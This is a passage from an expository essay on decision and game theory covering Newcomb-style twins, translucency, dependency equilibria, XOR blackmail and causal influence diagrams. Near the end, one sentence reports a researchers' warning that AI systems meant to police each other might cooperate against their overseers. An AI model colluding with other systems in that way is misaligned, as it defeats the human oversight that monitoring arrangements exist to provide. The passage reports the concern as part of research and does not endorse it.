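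The elimination rules out more choices in another of Halpern and Pass's games. Two players each announce 1, 2 or 3. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. A player who announces 1 gets exactly 1, and a player who announces 2 or 3 gets at least 1.5, so we delete 1. Now a player who announces 2 gets exactly 2, and a player who announces 3 gets at least 2.5, so both announce 3. A player who believes that the other would still be rational if she moved from 2 to 3 can't expect him to respond by dropping to 1. That fear might otherwise have kept her at 2, since his dropping to 1 would leave her with 1.5.

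The twins can fail the same requirement. Suppose there are only two states, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and that f leads from one to the other whenever either twin switches. Each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so each is rational in the first state and irrational in the second. A cooperating twin therefore cannot believe that the other would still be rational if she defected, and common counterfactual belief of rationality fails. Halpern and Pass's theorem guarantees only that cooperation is consistent with *some* selection function. To meet the requirement, the other player must have a reason to defect if she does, such as believing that if he cooperated, he would be cooperating alone. A firm that retaliates has such a reason, since holding off while its rival sues would only cost it r. The requirement therefore fits players who deter each other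 better than it fits players who are alike.

### How likely must detection be?

In experiments, people often cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, try to explain this by supposing that people believe they are translucent. They study *social dilemmas*, which they define as games with one Nash equilibrium and one outcome that maximises the players' total payoff, where every player does better in that outcome than in the equilibrium. A player cooperates if she plays her part in the payoff-maximising outcome and defects if she plays her part in the equilibrium.

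Their typical player intends to cooperate and thinks each of the others will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defection, each of them would detect the switch with probability α and defect in response. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, her expected payoff from cooperating is 2β. If she defects, the other player cooperates only if he was already going to and fails to detect the switch, which has probability (1 − α)β. Her expected payoff from defecting is therefore 1 + 2(1 − α)β, so cooperating is at least as good exactly when αβ is at least 1/2.

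This condition is hard to meet. A player who is certain that the other intends to cooperate must think detection at least 50% likely, and if β is 0.8, the required probability rises to 62.5%. If β is below 1/2, even certain detection is not enough. A small chance of a leak was enough for the firms only because the penalty was so large.

The same condition also follows from Lewis's argument about Newcomb's problem. The second player cooperates with probability β if the first cooperates and (1 − α)β if the first defects, a difference of αβ. With these payoffs, an expected-utility calculation favours cooperation when that difference is above 1/2, whether the difference comes from detection or from likeness.

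Capraro and Halpern apply the same reasoning to three other games. In the traveler's dilemma, two travelers claim compensation for identical damaged luggage. If their claims differ, both receive the lower amount, but the traveler who claimed less also gets a bonus and the other loses an equal penalty. In the public goods game, each player decides how much of a dollar to put in a pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the players. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and only the firm with the lowest price makes a sale. Experimenters had found the following patterns.

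| Game | Cooperation rises with | Cooperation falls with |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | benefit of cooperation | cost of cooperation |
| Traveler's dilemma | | size of bonus and penalty |
| Public goods | return on contributions; number of players | |
| Bertrand competition | | number of firms; lowest permitted price |

Adding players makes cooperation easier to justify in a public goods game but harder in Bertrand competition. In a public goods game with N players, where each dollar contributed returns ρ to every player, full contribution is rational when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5, then αβ must be at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 1/9 in a group of ten, because more people might notice a switch and stop contributing. In Bertrand competition, a firm that charges the high price earns something only if all the others charge it too, which has probability β^(N − 1). This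 probability shrinks as firms enter.

Capraro and Halpern derive the direction of every effect in the table, provided that the population contains many such players, with α and β spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. They do not estimate α or predict how many people will cooperate. Several rival theories do worse. In *quantal response equilibrium*, for example, players make mistakes but choose better-paying acts more often, which implies that fewer than half will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Nearly 80% cooperated in one experiment where the benefit was ten times the cost. But Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 theory, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all the same effects as Capraro and Halpern's. These experiments therefore can't show that people cooperate because they expect detection.

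In another experiment, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that 63% of people defected in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they did not know the other player's choice, and 90% when they did. Translucency could explain the difference, because detection can't change a choice that is already known. But someone who thinks that people like her tend to choose as she does would behave the same way, since her own act is no longer evidence about a choice she already knows. Capraro and Halpern suggest that their theory could also formalise what Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, in which people reason as if their thoughts influenced others while knowing that they don't.

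One objection is that the players in these experiments are anonymous and sit at computers, so nobody can read their faces. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs may not apply. They cite evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people give more and litter less, perhaps because people feel more visible. On this account, laboratory cooperators act rationally on a false belief, like Bonanno's person who turns the mislabelled hot tap. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that experimenters still need to check whether people hold this belief, and how strongly.

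They also define a *translucent equilibrium*, in which each player has correct beliefs about what the others are doing and is rational under some selection function f. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation and joint defection qualify, as does any case in which each player cooperates with probability at least 1/2. If we fix α, each player's α times the other's probability of cooperating must be at least 1/2, unless both always defect. The definition requires a player's beliefs about what the others do to be correct, but it doesn't require that they would really react to a switch as f specifies.

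### Players who would have predicted each other anyway

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, does not rely on detection. He assumes that the players know what the outcome will be, and that they would have known a different outcome if there had been one. He also assumes that all the players are rational and would still have been rational if any of them had chosen differently. The second assumption is stronger than common counterfactual belief of rationality because it includes the player who switches.

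Fourny considers games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. For each player, we find the highest payoff that she can guarantee herself whatever the others do, and we eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee. We then recalculate the guarantees using only the remaining outcomes and eliminate again, repeating until one outcome or none is left. If one is left, Fourny calls it the *perfectly transparent equilibrium* and proves that no other outcome is better for everyone.

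In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of 1 by defecting. This eliminates both outcomes in which one player cooperates alone, since the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 2, because joint cooperation is the only remaining outcome in which a player cooperates. That eliminates joint defection and leaves joint cooperation.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same answer in 1983 with a shorter argument, which he called *superrationality*. If reasoning alone determines the right choice, he argued, then all ideal reasoners in the same position will find it, so either all of them cooperate or all of them defect. They should compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and choose the best. This works only in symmetric games, where the players have the same options and interchangeable payoffs. Fourny proves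 that in such games his equilibrium, when it exists, is Hofstadter's outcome.

Fourny's procedure sometimes eliminates every outcome. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each gets 0 if both go straight and 2 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. Superrational drivers both swerve. In Fourny's procedure, each driver can guarantee himself 1 by swerving, so the crash is eliminated because it gives them only 0. Once the crash is eliminated, going straight guarantees 3. No outcome gives 3 to both drivers, so the remaining outcomes are eliminated too.

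What Fourny gains is an answer for asymmetric games, such as this one:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is the row player's best response to every column, and Right is the column player's best response to Bottom, so the Nash equilibrium gives them 5 and 6 respectively. In Fourny's procedure, the row player can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only Top-Left, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Right give both players at least these amounts. Among these three outcomes, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only Top-Left remains. Both players do better there than in the Nash equilibrium, though in some other games one of them does worse. In a sample of 12 million games of this size, about 9 million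 had a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

Fourny's explanation of why cooperating is rational relies on an outcome that the second round of elimination has just shown to be impossible under his assumptions. He says that if the row player had defected, the column player would have known this and defected too, so both would have received 1. The same problem arises in the larger game, where every outcome in the Bottom row is eliminated, leaving no consistent way to say what the row player would have got by choosing it. Fourny is aware of the problem and appeals to "impossible possible worlds", which logicians use to represent situations where the laws of logic fail. He also conjectures that players cannot have complete logical knowledge, rationality and knowledge of each other's strategies in every possible world. Soares and Fallenstein's deterministic agents raised much the same difficulty,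 since each considers an act that her own program rules out.

### Where the dependence comes from

Halpern and Pass work out what follows from a given selection function, but they don't say which function is correct. Their analysis works with either Lewis's, which holds the twin's choice fixed, or Leslie's, which changes it too. They leave this open to allow for any belief a player might have about how the others would react. For future work, they suggest limiting how much switching can change the probabilities a player assigns to the others' strategies and beliefs, to at most ε. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could then be rational only if ε were at least 1/2. This would limit the strength of the dependence but wouldn't explain what produces it.

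In the examples of leaks and guilty faces, ordinary causation produces the dependence. The firm's decision causes a leak, and the leak causes the rival to sue. A follower of causal decision theory who believed this would also hold off. Lewis could therefore accept the whole calculation and still defect against a twin, because α is zero if the twins' rooms are sealed.

Fourny's players can be in sealed rooms, so he needs a dependence between their choices that is not causal. In his 2018 note he equated counterfactual dependence with statistical correlation, but in the 2019 revision of *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* he separates them because correlation is always symmetric and counterfactual dependence need not be. His example of dependence without causation is a pair of entangled particles. Measurements on the two particles can match although neither measurement affects the other, and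 Fourny says that if one result had been different, the other would have been too. The match is well established, but the counterfactual is a further claim, and someone who rejects Leslie's counterfactual about his double can reject this one for the same reason.

Fourny does not claim that his selection function is the only correct one. He points out that the usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify whether the predictor would have foreseen a different choice, so it allows both readings Gallow distinguished. He adds that players will reach his equilibrium if they believe in perfect prediction, even if they are wrong. This may explain why some people cooperate, but if a player is unsure whether her choice and her twin's are linked, it gives her no reason to adopt that belief.

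Fourny says the link between the players' choices requires no telepathy, because both players apply the same laws of logic to the same assumptions. This is plausible for twins, and Hofstadter expects ideal reasoners to agree for the same reason. But shared reasoning lets the players predict each other only if it leads to an answer. In the game of chicken, Fourny's assumptions eliminate every outcome that the drivers could predict.

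## Can dependence be measured by how likely the choices are to match?

A player who cannot predict the other's choice with certainty may still estimate how likely they are to choose alike. Suppose a player in the standard prisoner's dilemma thinks the other player will match her choice with probability q, whichever act she chooses. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2q and defecting has an expected value of 3 − 2q, so under evidential theory, she should cooperate if q is above Lewis's threshold of 3/4.

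The words "whichever act she chooses" matter. Two strangers who each cooperate 10% of the time, independently, will match 82% of the time, because they both defect in 81% of games and both cooperate in 1%. That is well above 3/4, but neither has any reason to cooperate. Each cooperates 10% of the time whatever the other does, so cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 1.2.

What counts is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if she does:

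P(other cooperates | she cooperates) − P(other cooperates | she defects).

This difference, the gap, is 0 for the two strangers and 1 for exact twins. As with detection, cooperating is better exactly when the gap is above 1/2, but here the gap may measure only a resemblance rather than an effect of the player's act.

### An equilibrium for players who take their own acts as evidence

If both players reason in this way, their beliefs have to fit together. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, defined an equilibrium for such players. His definition starts with a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of acts. The probabilities represent people's beliefs about the players, who need not randomise.

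Let p(b | a) be the probability that the other player does b given that this player does a, and let u(a, b) be her payoff. Her conditional expected payoff from a is

E(a) = Σ p(b | a) u(a, b), summed over the other player's acts b.

The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for each player, every act with positive probability has a conditional expected payoff at least as high as any other act's. A player who considers switching in a Nash or correlated equilibrium keeps her beliefs about the others the same, whereas in Spohn's equilibrium she uses the beliefs she would have on learning that she had switched.

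Here is an example for the standard prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Defect | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Each player cooperates with probability 1/2. Given that the row player cooperates, the column player cooperates with probability 3/8 ÷ 1/2, or 3/4, so the row player's expected payoff from cooperating is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Given that the row player defects, the column player cooperates with probability 1/4, so the expected payoff from defecting is 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4, which is also 1.5. The column player's calculation is the same. Both acts have the same expected payoff for each player, so the distribution is a dependency equilibrium.

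The gap in this example is exactly 1/2, the only value at which a player can both cooperate and defect with positive probability. A player would do better by cooperating if the gap were larger, and by defecting if it were smaller.

Spohn found two families of such equilibria. In one, each player cooperates with probability x. Both cooperate with probability x(1 + x)/2, both defect with probability (1 − x)(2 − x)/2, and each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects has probability x(1 − x)/2. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + x. Setting x to 1/2 gives the example above.

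In the other family, the players' expected payoffs add up to 3 but need not be equal. At one extreme, joint cooperation, joint defection and the row player defecting alone each have probability 1/3, so the row player expects 2 and the column player expects 1. The column player can't do better by switching, because cooperating gives him an even chance of 2 or nothing, and defecting gives him 1, since the row player is then certain to defect too. So even in a symmetric game, one player can do worse than the other in equilibrium.

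### Acts that have probability zero

If both players are certain to cooperate, defection has probability zero, so the expected payoff given that a player defects is undefined. Spohn solves this problem with a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability and approach the intended distribution. He then compares the limits of the conditional expected payoffs. The intended distribution is an equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, every act with positive probability in the intended distribution has a limiting payoff at least as high as that of any alternative.

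Joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Suppose that, for some large number r, joint defection has probability 1/r, each lone-defector outcome has probability 1/r², and joint cooperation has the remaining probability. As r grows, the expected payoff from cooperating approaches 2. Defection becomes rare, but when one player defects, the other almost always does too, so the expected payoff from defecting approaches 1.

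Joint defection is one as well. Suppose each player cooperates by mistake with probability 1/r, independently of the other. As r grows, the payoff from defecting approaches 1 and the payoff from cooperating approaches 0.

The two sequences make different assumptions about the players. In the first, the players nearly always depart from the expected act together, as twins would, while in the second they depart separately, as strangers would. If we assumed shared departures when testing joint defection, the payoff from cooperating would approach 2 and joint defection would fail the test. But Spohn's definition requires only that some sequence work, so we can use a different sequence for each outcome. Halpern and Pass left the same freedom in the choice of selection function.

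The players therefore can't tell from the definition which equilibrium to expect. Spohn points out that in the prisoner's dilemma no dependency equilibrium gives either player more than joint cooperation does. That is a good reason to hope for joint cooperation, but a player who believes that the other will defect regardless can accept it and still defect.

Spohn's other examples show how much the definition allows. In matching pennies, two players each show a side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ. In one dependency equilibrium, the row player always wins, because the column player believes she will match whichever side he shows. In another, the column player always wins. Spohn also argues that any pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium.

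### How large is the set of equilibria?

Spohn called computing his dependency equilibria "a messy business", since it involves quadratic equations even for two players. Mathematicians later treated it as a problem in geometry. In an equilibrium where every act has positive probability, each player must expect the same payoff from all her acts. Multiplying out the fractions turns these requirements into polynomial equations in the probabilities. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, named the set of all solutions the *Spohn variety*. It includes solutions with negative or complex numbers. The solutions with only positive numbers are the dependency equilibria in which every outcome has positive probability.

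They worked out how large this set is for generic games, meaning games whose payoffs avoid special coincidences. If player i has dᵢ acts, the variety has dimension

(d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ) − 1 − [(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (dₙ − 1)].

For two players with two acts each, the dimension is 3 − 2 = 1, so the solutions form a curve. The dimension is 4 for three such players and 1,013 for ten. A generic game, by contrast, has only finitely many Nash equilibria. In some games few of the solutions are positive, but where equilibria of this kind exist, they usually come in continuous ranges.

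The prisoner's dilemma is not generic. Its curve breaks into two pieces, which correspond to Spohn's two families. *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* (Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal, 2025) proves that in every game with the payoff ranking of a prisoner's dilemma, infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than joint defection.

One way to shrink the set is to specify which players' choices may depend on each other. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) does this with a graph that links some players and not others. In a generic game with three players and two acts each, the solutions have four dimensions if every pair may be linked, form a curve if only one pair may be, and are isolated points if no pair is. With two players, though, the graph can only link them or not, and whether twins' choices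 are linked is the question in dispute.

The mathematicians also disagree with Spohn, and to some extent with each other, about outcomes that have probability zero. Portakal and Sturmfels set these cases aside. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, require the limits of the conditional payoffs to be equal, whereas Spohn requires only that the chosen act do at least as well as the others. They also let the approximating sequences contain negative and complex numbers in place of probabilities. In their prisoner's dilemma, this makes both outcomes in which only one player defects equilibria.

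Spohn's definition excludes the outcomes in which only one player defects. With the standard payoffs, the lone cooperator gets 0 and would expect at least 1 from defecting, whatever the other player did. Spohn's second family reaches these outcomes if we extend its formula far enough, but one of the four "probabilities" becomes negative along the way. A negative number can't describe what a player believes, so Spohn's definition seems better for explaining choice, though the other suits the geometry. Kidambi and colleagues return to Spohn's definition and prove that, under it, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in games with two players and two acts each. Under the definition in Portakal and Windisch, some games have Nash equilibria that aren't dependency equilibria.

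### Do people treat their own choices as evidence?

Shafir and Tversky's subjects cooperated 37% of the time when they didn't know the other player's choice and 10% of the time when they did. We might expect this if they treated their own choices as evidence about the other player's.

If similarity explains the extra cooperation, these people must have thought they were very similar to the strangers they were playing. Suppose a player has no idea what proportion of people cooperate. She treats every proportion as equally probable and counts her own choice as a single observation. By Bayes's rule, the probability that her opponent cooperates is then 2/3 if she cooperates herself and 1/3 if she defects. The gap is 1/3, which is too small to make cooperating the better choice under the standard payoffs. If she already knows that 37% of people cooperate, she learns nothing more about a randomly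 chosen opponent from her own choice, and the gap is zero.

So an evidential reasoner would need another reason to expect a match, and the cooperation rates don't show whether the subjects had one. The rates would be the same if the subjects had not thought through what they would do in each case, and so never noticed that they would defect in both.

### Shared causes and the tickle defence

Critics of evidential theory object that an act can be a sign of something it does nothing to bring about, as in the smoking lesion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes this objection and quotes Lewis's complaint that evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The objection also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players eat breakfast in the same canteen, and the meal puts them both in the same mood, which is equally likely to be generous or mean. Each player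 independently follows the mood 90% of the time, cooperating if it is generous and defecting if it is mean.

The two players match if both follow the mood or both go against it, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, above the 3/4 threshold. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so an evidential reasoner cooperates. But her choice to cooperate doesn't affect the breakfast, which is the only thing linking her to the other player.

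Defenders of evidential theory reply that she has left out something she knows, which is her own mood. If it is generous, the other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 2.8. If it is mean, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 1.2. Either way the gap between the probabilities is zero and defecting is worth more, so she should defect according to evidential theory as well as causal theory. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the inclination the agent can feel. It is associated with Ellery Eells, whom Spohn credits as the first to bring the agent's view of her own decision-making into decision theory. In the lesion case, a person who notices her craving for a cigarette learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting one, so she may as well smoke.

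The defence works only to the extent that people know themselves. A player who can't tell what mood the breakfast has put her in still has a gap of 0.64, so under evidential theory she should still cooperate. The defence also seems to prove too much, because if self-knowledge removes the correlation between the two diners, it might also remove the correlation between twins, and so their evidential reason to cooperate.

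Exact twins share their reasoning as well as their mood, so if one twin decides to override her generous mood, the other reasons the same way and overrides hers too. The diners don't share their reasoning, so if one of them overrides her mood, the other's probability of cooperating stays at 0.9.

### XOR blackmail

A correlation with the conclusion of someone's reasoning can still be a bad guide. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to ask for it. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. Logicians call "exactly one of the two" XOR, short for "exclusive or". The homeowner has received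 the letter, which explains all this.

Given the letter, if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner therefore pays, while a causal reasoner refuses because paying can't change whether she has termites.

The tickle defence doesn't help the evidential reasoner much here. The predictor forecasts her final choice, so knowing her initial inclination doesn't remove the correlation, which is perfect. Paying raises the probability that the house is sound from 0 to 1, as large a difference as in the case of exact twins.

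To see what is wrong with paying, compare people who would pay with people who would refuse.

| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Someone who would pay expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. Someone who would refuse expects to lose $10,000. Both are equally likely to have termites. Being willing to pay only changes when someone gets a letter, and means they pay $1,000 when their house has no termites. Among recipients, paying correlates with having no termites because the predictor chose whom to send letters to in a way that produces this correlation.

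An evidential theorist can answer that a sensible person would decide on a policy before any letter came. At that point even evidential reasoning favours refusing, since $10,000 is a smaller loss than $10,990. This works for someone who foresaw the scheme and can commit to a plan, but not for someone who first learns of it by opening the envelope, because she already has the evidence that makes paying look good.

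The twins pass the test that paying fails. Before either twin has learned anything, a pair who would cooperate can expect 2 each, and a pair who would defect can expect 1 each. The gap is 1 in both cases, so its size can't explain why the twins pass and paying fails. We also need to know where the correlation comes from. Spohn would agree, since he thought his equilibria were of interest only if they made causal sense, and he proposed that both players' choices have a common cause.

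### Cooperating with agents nobody can reach

An ambitious use of evidential reasoning concerns agents who can never interact. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilisations too far apart to affect each other, and some of their members may make decisions much as people on Earth do while wanting different things. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that such agents could benefit by taking each other's goals into account, an idea called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. An agent who takes others' goals into account gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and some of them will be furthering her goals.

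Cooperation between distant agents can leave everyone better off if efforts towards a single goal have diminishing returns. An agent who has already done most of what she can for her own goal where she is gives up little by working on someone else's, and may gain a good deal if distant agents work on hers. The agents don't need to exchange messages or promises, but each needs conditional beliefs about what the others will probably do if she cooperates and if she doesn't.

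Treutlein models this formally, using an extended version of Spohn's equilibrium. Each player has a *type*, which covers her values and circumstances, and doesn't know the other players' types. One of his examples has two types, equally likely for each player. A cooperative act produces 2 units of value by the standards of both types. A selfish act produces 3 units by the standards of the agent's own type and none by those of the other. Players care about value wherever it arises, and players of the same type always act alike.

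With only one other player, a player always expects more from acting selfishly than from cooperating. If she cooperates, she gets 2 from her own act, an average of 1 from the half chance that the other player shares her type and so cooperates too, and at most 1 from the half chance that his type differs, for a total of at most 4. If she acts selfishly, she gets 3 from her own act and an average of 1.5 from the chance that he shares her type, for a total of at least 4.5.

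With ten other players, the outcome is worth 22 to her if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone is selfish. Let the gap now be the amount by which her cooperating raises the probability that a player of the other type cooperates. Cooperating is better for her if the gap is above 0.6. As the number of players grows, the gap she needs falls towards 1/2 but never below it, because players who share her values also cooperate when she does, and each of them then produces 2 units for her instead of 3.

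That limit depends on the assumption that players of the same type always act alike. Suppose there are 1,000 others, half of each type, and that her cooperating raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point. She loses 1 unit through her own act and, on average, another 5 through the 500 players who share her values, but gains an average of 10 through the 500 who don't. A gap of 0.01 is now enough to make cooperating worthwhile, though it would be far too small in a dilemma between two players. Large numbers make up for weak correlation as long as her cooperating raises the probability of cooperation more than half as much for players with other values as for players with her own. People disagree about how strong such correlations are.

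The model relies on strong assumptions about the players. They must maximise expected utility conditional on their acts and be able to commit to a compromise in a single decision. They must start with the same probabilities over everyone's types, and this must be common knowledge. They must also agree on how likely each act is given any other. Treutlein calls this shared belief too restrictive unless something brings it about, such as repeated interaction or agents simulating each other. Most of his results also assume that each player's total value is a sum of separate contributions from the others, which rules out, for example, players who care about average happiness across the whole universe. The number of agents must also be finite, although the worlds most likely to be large enough are infinite.

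The players still have many equilibria to choose from. Treutlein extends Spohn's result and proves that a set of definite plans is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type of player as some equilibrium in which the players act independently. To narrow the choice, he suggests that distant agents might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the compromise with the largest product of the players' gains. But under that rule, some players can sometimes do better by compromising only among themselves.

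He sets aside the question of what makes distant decisions depend on each other, but explains why the conditional beliefs are hard to form. A player who wants to judge what a similar agent would do if she cooperated has to work out how that agent reasons. The agent is also trying to work out how she reasons, and may respond differently depending on what she is committed to doing. So she can't settle the probabilities first and then use them to choose, because some of her choices help determine those probabilities.

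## Can a causal diagram show how decision rules depend on each other?

A table of probabilities can show that two players' choices tend to match, but a *causal graph* can also show what makes them match. Each node is a variable, such as a player's act, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. The probabilities for each variable depend only on the nodes with arrows leading into it. To work out what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, we delete the arrows into it and fix its value, without changing how the other variables depend on one another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = x).

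The graph for the two diners whose breakfast put them in the same mood has an arrow from the mood to each diner's act and no arrow between the acts. If we see one diner cooperate, the other cooperates with probability 0.82. But if someone makes her cooperate, we delete the arrow from the mood to her act. Her act is then no longer a sign of the mood, so the other diner cooperates with probability 0.5. At that probability, her expected payoff is 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

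In a causal diagram of XOR blackmail, the termites and the prediction about whether the homeowner will pay both have arrows into the letter. Two independent causes of an event can become correlated once we know that the event happened.

### Decisions as nodes

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch adapted such graphs to games. Their *multi-agent influence diagrams* have nodes for chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the player knows that variable's value when she decides. A decision has no probabilities until the player adopts a decision rule, which gives the probability of each act for each thing she might observe.

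In the prisoner's dilemma, each decision has an arrow to both payoffs, and there is no arrow between the decisions. The rules can still bear on each other. Koller and Milch call one rule *strategically relevant* to another if the best choice of the second can change when only the first changes. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the test. We look for payoffs and probabilities that fit the graph, and for two combinations of rules that differ only in the first rule, such that some choice of the second rule is best in one combination but not in the other. (A further clause deals with situations that have probability zero.)

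One player's rule is relevant to another's if the other's best choice depends on it under some payoffs that fit the graph, even if the players don't face those payoffs. The friends choosing between two cafés have the same graph as the prisoners, and each friend's best choice depends on the other's rule. Each rule is therefore relevant to the other in this graph, even though defecting is best against every rule under the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

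Now suppose the column player sees the row player's act before he chooses. We add an arrow from her decision to his, and his rule specifies what he does after each of her acts. He can find the best reply to each act without knowing what rule produced it, so her rule is no longer relevant to his. His rule is still relevant to hers, so we can work out his first and then hers, which is backward induction. In the prisoner's dilemma, he defects after either act, so she defects too.

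### A second layer for the rules

Strategic relevance is a property of an influence diagram, but the diagram doesn't show it with arrows. Hammond and colleagues add these arrows in their *mechanised games*, where every variable gets a second node for whatever generates it. A decision gets a node for the player's decision rule, a chance event gets one for its probabilities, and a payoff gets one for the payoff function. Arrows into a rule node show what the player takes into account when she chooses her rule.

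The modeller also has to specify how each player chooses, by listing the rules the player might adopt for every setting of the nodes she responds to. A list can contain several rules, because the player may be indifferent between them. It usually contains her best responses, but Hammond and colleagues allow any principle of choice, such as settling for a rule that is nearly the best.

For two strangers in the prisoner's dilemma, the upper layer has an arrow from the row player's rule to the column player's and another back. These arrows form a loop, which ordinary causal graphs can't contain. Hammond and colleagues treat the loop as a set of conditions that must all hold at once. A combination of rules is a *rational outcome* if each player's rule is on her list, given the other players' rules. When players choose best responses and each makes one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash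 equilibria.

A game may have several rational outcomes or none, so the answer to a question about it is a set. In the café game, the first friend's possible expected payoffs are {2, 3, 1.2}, one for each equilibrium. In matching pennies, if neither player may randomise, no pair of rules satisfies both conditions, so the set is empty. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, only joint defection satisfies them, and each player's expected payoff is 1.

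An arrow from her rule to his means that he would choose differently, at least with some payoffs, if her rule were different and he expected it to be. It doesn't represent a signal between the strangers' rooms. If he can read her rule before choosing his own, however, the arrow does describe a physical process, and there is no arrow back because her rule is already in place. If he chooses best responses, he defects whatever he reads. But if he copies whatever rule he reads, then, like the firm that fears a leak, she has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate.

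### Changing an act and changing a rule

We can intervene in two ways on the player whose rule is copied. Suppose her rule is to defect. If someone makes her cooperate at the last moment, we delete the arrow from her rule to her act. The copier has already read her rule, so he defects and she gets 0. This intervention is much like Lewis's small miracle. If someone instead changes her rule to cooperating before the copier reads it, he cooperates and she gets 2.

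Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *post-policy* if the other players have already chosen their decision rules, and *pre-policy* if those players know about it and can respond. They represent a post-policy intervention as a change to an act and a pre-policy intervention as a change to the rule behind it. In their main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm sees only whether the worker went to university. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university, and the firm hires them all but would reject anyone who had gone.

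Suppose someone makes the worker attend without the firm's knowledge. The firm rejects the worker, whose average payoff is −1.5. If the firm instead knows before it sets its policy that the worker must attend, it can learn nothing about character from a degree. Hiring is worth 0.5 to the firm on average and rejecting is worth −0.5, so it hires, and the worker's average payoff is 3.5. The worker attends in both cases, but the results differ because of what the firm knew when it chose its rule. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, makes the same point about a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one producer depends on whether the others know about it and adapt.

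Lewis's problem of what to hold fixed also arises when we ask how a game would have gone if one player's rule had been different. Suppose we know that two friends met at the east café, and that an unrelated pair in another city met at their own west café. If the first friend's rule had been to go west, her friend's rule would have changed too. On one principle that Hammond and colleagues describe, we work out every rule afresh, so the other pair might have met somewhere else. On another, we keep every rule that the change cannot affect, so the other pair would still have met at their west café. The second principle seems right for this example. Hammond and colleagues use the first for simplicity, and provide a procedure for the second.

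### Two graphs for the twins

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this second layer to compare decision theories. Their twins are agents with identical source code, which a computer compiles into the same decision rule for both. Such cases interest them partly because AI systems, unlike people, have code that others can copy or inspect. They also warn that systems meant to police each other might cooperate against their overseers.

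We can draw a graph of the twins with a node for the source code and an arrow from it to each twin's rule. The rules match because they have a common cause. Intervening on one twin's rule changes the physical result of one compilation and leaves the other twin's rule as it was, so an agent who uses this graph will defect.

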